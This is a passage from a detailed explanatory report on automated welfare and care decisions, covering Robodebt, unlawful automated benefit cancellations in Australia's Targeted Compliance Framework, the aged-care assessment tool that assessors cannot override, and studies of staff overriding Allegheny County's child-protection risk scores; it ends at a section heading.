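Warnings also came from appeals. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous first-tier tribunal decisions rejected averaging without stopping the scheme. Each decision corrected only one person's debt. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, reports that Social Services' lawyers sought advice in September 2017 to justify averaging that was already under way. In 2018, the head of Human Services raised concerns about legality with the department's chief counsel. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke social security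 law, more than four years after officials in both departments first heard of the problem.

Several of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) address this failure to share legal concerns. Budget proposals should state whether they need a change in the law, and include any legal advice on that question when they go to ministers. Social Services and Services Australia should disclose legal advice to each other where their work overlaps. A department that receives draft advice should have it finalised within three months or record why it was not. Senior officials should hear about tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues, and agency heads should have a statutory duty to make sure their agencies help the Ombudsman.

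### Debts, refunds and compensation

The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission lists 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 in the programme that followed and 247,459 in another that began in October 2018. The total is about 1.15 million, though not all reviews led to a debt. Roughly 81% took place after the public criticism of late 2016, so an effective response to that criticism could have prevented most of the harm.

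When the Federal Court approved a first class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to cancel the debts and refund the money, and in 2022 it distributed about A$112 million in compensation.

The claimants' lawyers reopened the case in 2024. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, with A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Eligible people who registered in time can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The lawyers expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. The first payments from individual assessments should come in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme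 ended.

### "Must" becomes "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises job seekers who miss appointments, fail to apply for enough jobs or neglect other conditions of their benefits. The government contracts private and non-profit employment companies, known as providers, to set most of these tasks and record failures. Enough failures put a person in the Penalty Zone. There, the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. After the third, the person loses the benefit for four weeks and has to reapply. Services Australia decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system that supports it.

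Until April 2022, the law required officers to reduce or cancel a person's payment if they found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may" and required officers to consider whether a penalty was the right response, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but attended later that day.

The agencies did not change the software. As a result, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the system cancelled a payment as soon as an officer found no reasonable excuse and recorded the failure. The process gave officers no step at which to decide against cancelling, and they did not know they were supposed to make that decision. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected,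 compared with an average of 16% of people using the provider-run service.

Officers had reviewed every one of these cases, and their review had some effect on the question they were still asking. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures recorded against people in the Penalty Zone over the same period. After speaking to the job seeker, officers rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900, most often because of illness or confusion about what the person had to do or when. Nobody established how many of the other 73% were wrong. Providers' records were often thin, and in the examples the Ombudsman's staff reviewed, the outcome depended most on how well job seekers could explain their circumstances to someone they did not know.

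### Why the checks missed it

DEWR had prepared the amendment because it believed the change would bring the law closer to existing practice. Its policy team thought the department's lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that nobody had considered the legal effect on automated cancellations.

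In April 2021 Services Australia asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that it intended no change to policies or processes and understood that Services Australia had identified no impacts. Services Australia raised nothing further and could not produce a record of how it had concluded that there were no impacts. A written answer to its question, explaining how an officer would exercise the new discretion in the software, would probably have exposed the fault a year before the law took effect.

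In later checks, the agencies took it for granted that the software was lawful. DEWR tested new versions against its business rules, the instructions that the software is meant to follow, but could not show that these tests also compared the system with the Act. Services Australia ran quality checks for decisions that lacked support in legislation, but staff believed automatic cancellation was lawful, so they would have passed an unlawful cancellation. This was a failure of validation, because the agencies did not check whether the software's specification still followed the law.

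The Law Council of Australia has called for people to audit randomly selected automated decisions, according to a Senate committee's chapter in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*. These audits would have found this fault only if the auditors had checked the decisions against the Act instead of the agencies' own guidance.

DEWR already had reason to distrust the system. In April 2020 its IT staff found an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, and they later found a second with the same effect. The two errors affected 1,165 people, and DEWR did not release fixes until August and September 2023. The fixes caused a third error, which wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people. In June 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte completed a review of the system but could give no assurance about the integrity of its decisions. According to InnovationAus' *Australia's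 automated compliance tech a global outlier*, none of the four countries in the review's comparison relied on high automation, and any automation they used was mostly for analysis, not enforcement.

### Ten months from warning to pause

The discovery came by chance, when outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising DEWR on something else.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem |
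| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses these cancellations without announcing it |
| September 2024 | Lawyers finalise the advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR briefs the Ombudsman's office |
| 26 February 2025 | DEWR's secretary tells a Senate committee that 964 people may be affected |
| June 2025 | DEWR begins contacting those people |

DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request the first legal advice. The advice then remained in draft for about six months, twice the limit that the Royal Commission had recommended for Social Services and Services Australia in 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped cancelling benefits in September 2023, but found that it knew enough to act by March 2024. By continuing, DEWR left job seekers to bear the risk that its decisions were unlawful. A temporary pause would have done the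 department little harm by comparison, since it could still have penalised people later if the advice had been in its favour.

The pause did not reach everyone promptly. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters that warned job seekers of cancellation.

DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an officer had exercised the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 had received an average of about A$1,450. DEWR's review therefore suggests that around two-thirds of those affected should have kept their payments. The true share may be higher, because only 54 of the 361 people DEWR asked for more information replied, and 37 of those 54 then qualified. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged this process unfair because it made people find old evidence to remedy the agencies' mistake,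 which was also one of Robodebt's worst features.

### Three organisations and one penalty

Providers, Services Australia and DEWR each controlled part of the process and shared information about errors poorly. DEWR's desktop checks removed almost one in five of the failures providers had recorded, but DEWR could not clearly explain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman how it used that figure. It first described a monitoring app that would alert it to suspicious patterns, such as a sudden rise in demerits, then said the app was unfinished. From July 2022 to July 2024, DEWR issued 11 warning notices to providers and put one provider on a performance improvement plan, while providers suspended payments 1,373,295 times in 2023–24 alone.

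Suspensions in the Penalty Zone have the same timing problem, because the system stops the payment as soon as a provider records a failure, before Services Australia has looked at the case. Many of the people with those 4,900 rejected failures had therefore probably lost income while they waited. The Ombudsman recommended that the agencies review automatic suspension and ideally give people five days to respond before suspending payment. Services Australia marked the recommendation "not accepted", saying the decision belonged to DEWR. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the second report's recommendations "as they pertain to the department" and described some as a shared responsibility.

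DEWR accepted all seven recommendations in the first report, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. The recommendations included annual training on discretion, continuing checks that the system complies with the law, and a plan for finding and correcting large-scale errors. In the *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR's secretary also promised not to resume payment reductions or cancellations until the department could clearly show that the process was lawful.

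The government later announced A$44 million to fix known system problems and fund other work on the framework. Most of it will go towards human decision-makers who can consider individual circumstances, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report linking stigma against welfare* (2026). More staff should help if the software lets them decline to cancel benefits and providers give them better records.

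### A general law, still unfinished

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services (recommendation 17.1). It said that where an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review, and the agency's website should explain in plain language how the process works. Agencies should also make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In recommendation 17.2, the Commission proposed that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness, bias and usability.

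Both recommendations address the rules and the people who run them, and neither would require a person to approve each decision. This approach suits both failures. An outside lawyer reviewing the business rule that cancelled payments whenever there was no reasonable excuse could have compared it with the word "may" in the Act. An auditor with access to Robodebt's rules could have tested averaging against real payslips.

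In 2023 the government accepted recommendation 17.1 and promised "appropriate oversight" of automation, possibly through a new or existing body, according to Information Age's *Govt commits to automation overhaul after robodebt*. A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) records meetings with 46 stakeholders, more than 40 submissions and 20 survey responses. In an August 2025 update, the department promised to use this feedback to carry out recommendation 17.1 but gave no date for legislation.

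The 2022 Act that introduced the discretion also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility for people using digital employment services. After the Royal Commission reported, the secretary deferred it to wait for the general framework, so that it would be consistent with the wider reform. It still did not exist in August 2025, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that the secretary could have made it and revised it later.

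In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better and may help with systemic harm, but do little about the deeper structural causes. The Robodebt record partly supports this view. Australia already had an Ombudsman and a tribunal, but officials misled the Ombudsman and carried on with the scheme despite the tribunal.

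On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill as a private member's bill. She cited Robodebt and an aged-care assessment tool whose results assessors could not change. According to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, provide human oversight of high-risk decisions and the power to override them, and give people a right to a fast review. In the compliance framework, an override would have given officers the choice that the software did not allow. It would have helped less with Robodebt unless managers had also told officers to stop treating an average as proof. Chaney's page on the bill records no stage after its introduction, and private members' bills rarely become law in Australia without government support.

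## Australia's aged-care assessment tool: assessors who cannot change the result

The aged-care tool that Chaney cited is the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An assessor uses it to record an older person's health and abilities, and its software calculates how much government-funded help that person will get at home. Since 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act and the Support at Home programme took effect, assessors have had to accept the calculated funding level even if they believe it is wrong. The IAT still has an override button, but the department that runs the tool says the law bars assessors from using the button to change the funding level. The job-seeker system had the opposite problem, because the law gave officers a choice that the software left out.

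### From the interview to a funding level

According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. The assessor, who works for an organisation contracted by the government, asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances and enters the answers in the tool. Depending on those answers, the assessor may also use some of 11 clinically validated instruments, such as standard tests of memory, depression or continence.

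An algorithm then turns the answers into a classification, which sets the level of funding. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) describes the algorithm's three layers in internal papers released under freedom-of-information law. The algorithm identifies what the person can do, accounts for how well their needs are already met, and adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and support. The adjustment uses regression equations, formulas that give each factor a numerical weight. The result is a Support at Home level, a place in the separate Commonwealth Home Support Program, or no ongoing home support.

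A different algorithm puts Support at Home applicants into priority categories by urgency. An applicant can therefore get the right funding level and still wait too long for it.

An assessment delegate makes the formal decision. This official has the legal power to approve services and set the classification, and must follow the criteria in the Aged Care Rules 2025.

Suppose an assessor visits a woman with early dementia who can still dress and cook but has twice left the gas on. The tool assigns her level 3, but the assessor thinks she needs level 4. The delegate can request a correction within 42 days of the decision if the assessor mistyped an answer. But if every answer is right, neither the assessor nor the delegate may raise the level. The woman or her registered supporter then has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing to reconsider.

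### A button with few permitted uses

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing set out the restriction in a new edition of its assessment manual, released the day before the new Act began. Assessors may override the tool to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or to recommend residential care when they are not also recommending ongoing home support. They may not move someone from level 3 to level 4. In talking points for calls to assessment organisations, the department said the Rules were prescriptive and did not allow an ongoing classification different from the tool's.

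An assessor who presses the override button anyway has to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessor's employer as part of managing the employer's contract, although it promised to start with a "supportive and educational approach".

The assessor cannot change the result, so this is not human-in-the-loop review. A trained clinician is present throughout, but can neither correct a wrong funding level nor change a correct one to a wrong one, so the remaining error rate is the software's own. The department responds that assessors use their clinical judgement when they complete the tool. That judgement matters, because a poor interview will produce a poor classification, but assessors can apply it only to the inputs.

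The restriction could also hide assessors' disagreement with the tool. An assessor who has learned which answers raise the funding level might exaggerate a client's difficulties to get the result that an override would once have given. An auditor who later checked the file would see answers that matched the result, without the written reason that an override leaves.

HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that assessors had been told they could exercise clinical judgement over the algorithm's results. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the system a betrayal of the group's intentions. According to Aged Care Guide, it emerged at Senate estimates, the hearings where senators question officials, that nobody had consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

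### What 22,000 trials could show

The department defends the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the classification algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). But Aged Care Guide reports from Senate estimates that the algorithm was never trialled before rollout.

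These accounts can be reconciled. The pilot ran for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments, mainly to supply data for refining the classification system. It tested whether assessors could use the questions, but not whether the finished algorithm puts people at the right level.

The department hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to review the pilot data. The firm assessed whether the data were fit for building a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. It did not examine the modelling. It wrote that the possibility of a human still making the final funding decision was an important consideration in its review, and that whether the system could do without one was outside its scope. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without affecting anyone's funding. The department can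 cite the review in support of its data, but not in support of removing the override.

The pilot produced little data for some instruments. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed each of the instruments for depression and for urinary and faecal incontinence. Taylor Fry thought this probably reflected how few people met the criteria for those tests. Use of the memory and cognition tests, including the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, was very low for the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded assessors of their importance. The department later told assessors that they could not override the tool for First Nations people but should consider culturally appropriate instruments, so the quality of those instruments' data matters a good deal. The 200,000 later assessments may have supplied the missing data.

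The Ombudsman objected that the department's trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The objection is serious because changing one threshold or weight in an algorithm can move many people to a different level. The 2024–25 assessments also took place before the department restricted the override, so they cannot show how well the tool works when no clinician can correct it.

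Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* raises the more basic problem that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to need or what happens to them. The designers built the algorithm from experts' estimates of how much support a person with a given set of assessment answers would need, and experts can disagree about such estimates. The article adds that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that these errors compound. As an illustration, if each instrument were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, a person who took three would have a 14% chance of at least one wrong score, and a person who took all 11 would have a 43% chance. Many errors would be too small to change the funding level, but the calculation shows why validating each instrument separately does not validate the combination.

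### Requests for review

Aged Care Guide lists the outcomes of what appear to be requests for review, from the period when a bill to restore the override was before the Senate.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---:|
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they either affirmed or altered, but only 24% of all 541 on the list. The higher figure better measures how often reviewers change a contested decision once they examine it. Neither figure is the tool's error rate, since people who got too little support have the most reason to ask for a review.

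The list gives no reasons either. If reviewers have to apply the same Rules as delegates, they can correct a wrong answer about the woman's memory but not a formula that gives memory too little weight. Many of the 132 changes could therefore reflect mistakes in assessments, and a fault in the algorithm could go uncorrected in every review.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, argues that a system based on complaints puts too much of the burden on older people, especially those who lack the confidence, support or capacity for a formal process. The Inspector-General was writing about complaints to the aged-care regulator, but a 28-day deadline for a written request creates much the same difficulty. People with dementia and no family nearby are among the least likely to ask for a correction, even though they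 are among the most likely to need one.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in mid-April 2026. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners supported the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. Other critics doubted that it would go far enough. HelloCare reported their argument that examining complaints but not the system was like auditing wrong answers without checking the formula.

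The report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman said current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they judge a result clinically inappropriate. This supports the department's reading of the law, so a manual that allowed assessors more discretion would not solve the problem.

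The Ombudsman also found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's inputs lead to a result, and that the department had not complied with the two Robodebt recommendations on explaining and auditing automated decisions. The Royal Commission had addressed its proposal for an audit body to the government as a whole, so the department was only partly responsible for that failure. The department could still have commissioned an outside audit of its algorithm in the meantime. The National Audit Office has listed the assessment system as a possible audit topic.

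The main recommendation was legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

Under the proposed test, a clinician can argue about whether level 3 is clinically appropriate for the woman who left the gas on. But "best interests", taken literally, would let a delegate override nearly any result, because more funding would be in the interests of almost every applicant. Parliament or the department would have to define "best interests" more tightly for the power to remain an exception.

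The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The critics quoted in April were right about that. The finding of unreasonable administration still holds, because a department ought to have a way to correct a plainly inappropriate result even if such results are rare. But how much good an override would do depends heavily on how often the results are wrong.

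### Could an outsider reproduce a result?

On 6 October, less than three weeks before the report came out, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was unsure whether the information was enough for independent experts to recalculate a person's result.

In October 2025, an official discussing the Robodebt recommendation on transparency wrote in an email, since released by the department, that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official also noted that the Rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations for compounding factors. A year later, the Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The two descriptions are compatible, because staff with access to the equations could follow a calculation from start to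 finish, while an applicant's lawyer who had only the Rules would have to stop after the first two layers.

To reproduce the woman's level 3, an outside expert would need her recorded answers and the rules in the version of the software used on the day of her assessment. Those rules include how it converts each answer into a number, every threshold and weight, and how it treats tests she did not take. A general description of the factors would not be enough. The department could also release a few hundred anonymised assessments with their results, so that outsiders could test whether calculations based on the published rules gave the same results.

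The October release concerned the classification algorithm, which sets funding levels. A separate priority algorithm ranks applicants by urgency, so an expert who reproduced every funding level still could not explain why one level 3 applicant ranked as more urgent than another.

Reproducing the tool's results would also show only that the software follows its formula, much as DEWR's tests showed that its system followed the business rules. Whether level 3 gives a woman with early dementia enough help is a clinical question that requires evidence from outside the tool.

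### Consistency and discretion

The department argues first that a fixed result is fair, because two people with the same needs should get the same funding, wherever they live and whichever assessor visits them. The Council of Elders (2026), which advises the government, acknowledged that equity problems were common under the previous arrangements. Money is also limited. An assessor visiting someone at home has good reason to give that person the benefit of the doubt, but cannot see the people who would wait longer as a result.

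This argument is reasonable, and the residual-error formula shows when it holds. Suppose the algorithm gets 5% of funding levels wrong and assessors with an override would correct half of those errors. In 10,000 assessments, they would correct 250 of 500. If they also changed 1% of the correct results to wrong ones, they would add 95 errors, leaving 345. If they changed 4%, they would add 380, and the total would rise to 630. The break-even point is about 2.6%. No one has published either rate for the IAT, so neither side can show that its position would produce fewer errors.

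Some features of the IAT do favour the override, though. An aged-care assessor has just interviewed the applicant, often at home, and may have seen things that the form has no place for, whereas nothing in the Dutch caseworker's file could reveal that the register entry was outdated. The government has already paid for the visit, so asking the assessor whether the result looks right would add very little cost.

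The tool is also less consistent than one might expect from its fixed formula, because removing the override standardises only the final calculation. The Council of Elders noted that uneven training leads assessors to produce differing assessments. If one assessor records "needs some help" where another records "independent", the algorithm will turn that difference into different funding levels.

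Consistent results can still be wrong. Open Forum warns that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would and underestimate cognitive, safety and complex care needs. If it placed everyone with early dementia one level too low, people with similar needs would receive similar funding, but all of them would receive too little. The warning remains a hypothesis until someone compares the algorithm's results with independent clinical judgements.

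A government that cannot fund everyone at once can still assess people's needs accurately and be open about the shortage by using waiting lists or partial funding, both of which Support at Home already has. If the tool instead gives people lower classifications to fit the budget, the public cannot see how large the shortage is. The Inspector-General of Aged Care accepts that the tool is meant to deliver consistency but believes that it also serves to ration access and limit spending.

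Low classifications may not save much money. Her submission puts the annual cost to taxpayers at about A$123,000 for a person in residential care and A$30,000 for a person supported at home. If a classification one level too low saved a hypothetical A$10,000 a year, one person's extra year in residential care would cancel a year's savings from about nine people. Comparing these averages somewhat exaggerates the difference, because people in residential care usually need more help to begin with.

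Overrides can also improve consistency, because each one records a clinician's disagreement and the reason for it. If assessors across the country kept raising the level for people with dementia, managers would have reason to examine how the algorithm weighs memory. They could also examine any organisation that overrode the algorithm far more often than the rest. The department promised to monitor the algorithm's results and update it regularly, but by forbidding these overrides it gave up one of the easiest ways to learn where the algorithm fails.

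### The bill, the escalation route and the reviews

Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* that on 9 February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged-care advisory panel, has also compared the tool to Robodebt, and 21 federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. The comparison with Robodebt is stronger on the loss of human judgement than on the law, because Robodebt broke social security law, whereas the Rules prescribe the result that aged-care assessors object to.

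Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors override the tool. Aged Care Insite reports that the bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor Party has a majority and moved to shut down debate. Ruston says the tool consistently under-assesses older people. No published evidence so far establishes this, but her bill would be worth having even if the tool erred in both directions.

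The government has preferred escalation. In June, HelloCare dismissed the government's proposed route as a modest administrative fix. The government now expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. This could help someone whose situation the designers never foresaw. It would do much less about a systematic fault. If the tool set the level too low for thousands of people with early dementia, their cases would not be exceptional. An override would also work sooner, because the assessor could act before the decision took effect, without waiting for the older person to object.

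By July the government was reconsidering its total reliance on the algorithm, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care. She called for clinical assessors to be able to override inappropriate results by 31 December 2026, and for the government to act on the Ombudsman's findings within six months of their release, which would mean late April 2027. On 26 November, Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms. The committee's recommendation does not bind the government. The January route, as described so far, is narrower than what either the Inspector-General or the committee asked for.

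The government has also announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, which should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027. The review could provide the missing error rate if independent clinicians reassessed a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's results. The clinicians would need to visit the applicants, because a reassessment based only on the recorded answers would repeat any mistakes made in the first interview.

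## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County: staff who overrode wrong scores

Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can override their software, a power that Australia's aged-care assessors lost. The software gives a report a risk score, but staff decide whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor can set aside even the highest score. For the software's first 17 months, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Researchers later compared how staff had treated right and wrong scores, a test that would have been unethical to set up deliberately.

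### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When a teacher or relative reports a concern about a child, a call screener takes down the allegation, searches county records for the people involved and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means opening an investigation. A supervisor then reads the file and makes the final decision. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of some reports, including those of physical and sexual abuse. The tool matters only for the rest, which make up about four-fifths of the total and include reports of neglect, truancy and parents' drug use.

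*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool's first version, which used two statistical models. One estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if staff screened the report out. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if staff screened it in. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff only the family's highest score. If one child scored 1 and 15 on the two models and a sibling scored 10 and 3, staff saw a 15.

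A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still screen the report out after documenting a reason. The county thus combined case-by-case review with managerial approval, which was required only to override a mandatory screen-in.

The rules have since changed. In November 2018 the county dropped the model that predicted repeat reports, because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes two newer "protocols". The default is to screen in a report that scores 18 to 20 if a child under 16 lives in the household, and to screen out a report that scores 1 to 12 if every child is aged seven or older. In these cases the screener sees the protocol's name instead of a number. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the county says they regularly do. The investigator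 who later visits the family never sees the score.

### The wrong-score study

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the period when the software was faulty. Its live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some items, so a parent with a long record could appear to have none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low or far too high.

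The researchers recalculated the scores from correct inputs and compared them with the scores staff had seen. They left out referrals with no score, those the law required staff to investigate, and those about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals covering 27,575 child records. They also examined decisions from the 19 months before the county began using the tool.

Staff screened in about 45% of referrals before and after the tool launched, so it had more effect on which families they investigated than on how many.

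| Referrals | Share screened in |
|---|---:|
| Flag would have been correct, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Flag would have been correct, after launch | 71% |
| Flag displayed, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Flag displayed in error | 57% |

Staff were less likely to follow a flag that the software had displayed in error. The 66% rate includes those wrong flags, so the rate for correct flags must have been higher, and the difference between correct and wrong flags is more than nine percentage points. Staff still investigated more than half of the families whom the software had wrongly flagged.

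Staff responded better to scores that were too low than to scores that were too high. Among referrals that displayed a score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Whether a score was too high made little difference to their decisions, except at the top of the scale. Staff therefore guarded better against missing a child in danger than against investigating a family unnecessarily. It may be easier to spot an alarming fact that a score doesn't reflect than to be sure that there is nothing alarming to find.

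De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the corrections mainly to the other information available to staff, who had the caller's account and could open the county's records. Those records still held the correct history when the score's inputs were wrong. If the records had also been wrong, staff would have had little besides the phone call to rely on.

Many staff had also learned to decide cases before the tool existed. The tool gave them a score without an explanation, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have helped or harmed. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault by showing a zero where the file recorded several earlier reports, or it might have led staff to think they didn't need to open the file.

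### A wrong score and a wrong decision

The study measures whether staff agreed with a correctly calculated score, not whether they made the correct decision about a family. Suppose that 20 of every 100 displayed flags were wrong, an invented figure. The published rates then imply that staff screened out about 9 referrals with wrong flags and 25 with right ones. If the recalculated score were the right answer, the detection rate would be 43%, the spoiling rate about 32%, and review would have added more errors than it removed.

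That conclusion would be unfair to the staff, because the score estimated what might happen over two years and used little of what the caller had just said. Because of these limits, the recalculated score cannot establish that the 25 decisions were wrong or that the other 9 were right. Many of the 25 families may not have needed an investigation.

Staff could depart from a wrong score without noticing that it was wrong. A screener who ignored the tool and relied on the file would agree more with a score calculated from that file than with a faulty one. Staff did pay some attention to the tool, because their decisions followed the recalculated scores more closely after the launch. Yet among referrals that should have been flagged, they screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. It is therefore hard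 to attribute the whole rise from 58% to 71% to the flag itself. Staff may have learned which family histories tend to produce high scores, or something else may have changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of a policy change at the time, while Cheng and colleagues mention several.

The best evidence that some overrides were sensible is what investigators later decided. Among screened-in referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low and in 15% of the others. They had not seen the scores, so the scores could not have influenced them directly. But opening a case is still the agency's judgement, and it depends partly on the same family history. Families whom staff screened out were not investigated, so those decisions cannot be checked in this way.

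The fault affected scores until December 2017. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not say how the county found it. Staff who have good reasons to disagree with a score may never suspect that the software miscalculated it.

### Black and white families

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had followed the tool without any staff judgement, screening in every child with a score of 15 or more. The county has never proposed this, but it gives a baseline for measuring the effect of staff judgement. The tool alone would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

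The county then told the researchers that its own analysis used different data and exclusions, partly because the identifier the researchers had used sometimes mixed up children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with a new dataset.

| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap in points | Gap in original data |
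|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9 |

The main finding still held, but the improvement over the period before the tool almost disappeared. On these figures, staff avoided a disparity that the tool would have created, but the tool did little to reduce the disparity already present in their decisions.

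One reason for choosing a cut-off of 15 was that the tool alone would then have screened in about as many children as staff did. That reason is weaker in the new data, where the tool alone would have screened in about 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% for staff. Investigating fewer children could narrow the gap between the two groups' rates without any better judgement, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because the ratio between the rates also fell, from 1.36 to 1.16. In the original data, staff had the smaller gap at every cut-off the researchers tried from 10 upwards.

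A smaller gap does not prove that staff made better decisions. Some difference would be justified if Black children in the county were more often in danger, but even a 7-point gap could be too large if people report Black families too readily, as several screeners believed. Cheng and colleagues do not establish how much of the disparity that staff removed was unwarranted.

Stapleton and colleagues also tried to measure accuracy. They counted a screen-in as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was reported again within two months, and a screen-out as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the tool alone was correct 51.0% of the time and staff 46.5%. In the new data, the tool was correct 48.4% of the time and staff 50.4%. They concluded that neither could be called more accurate. The screening decision also affects the outcome, because an investigation can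 lead to foster care, and nobody knows what would have happened to a screened-out child after an investigation. Cheng and colleagues contrast their findings on disparity with the view of the scholar Ben Green, who argues that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, and with experiments in which human discretion made racial bias worse.

### What staff knew and what they guessed

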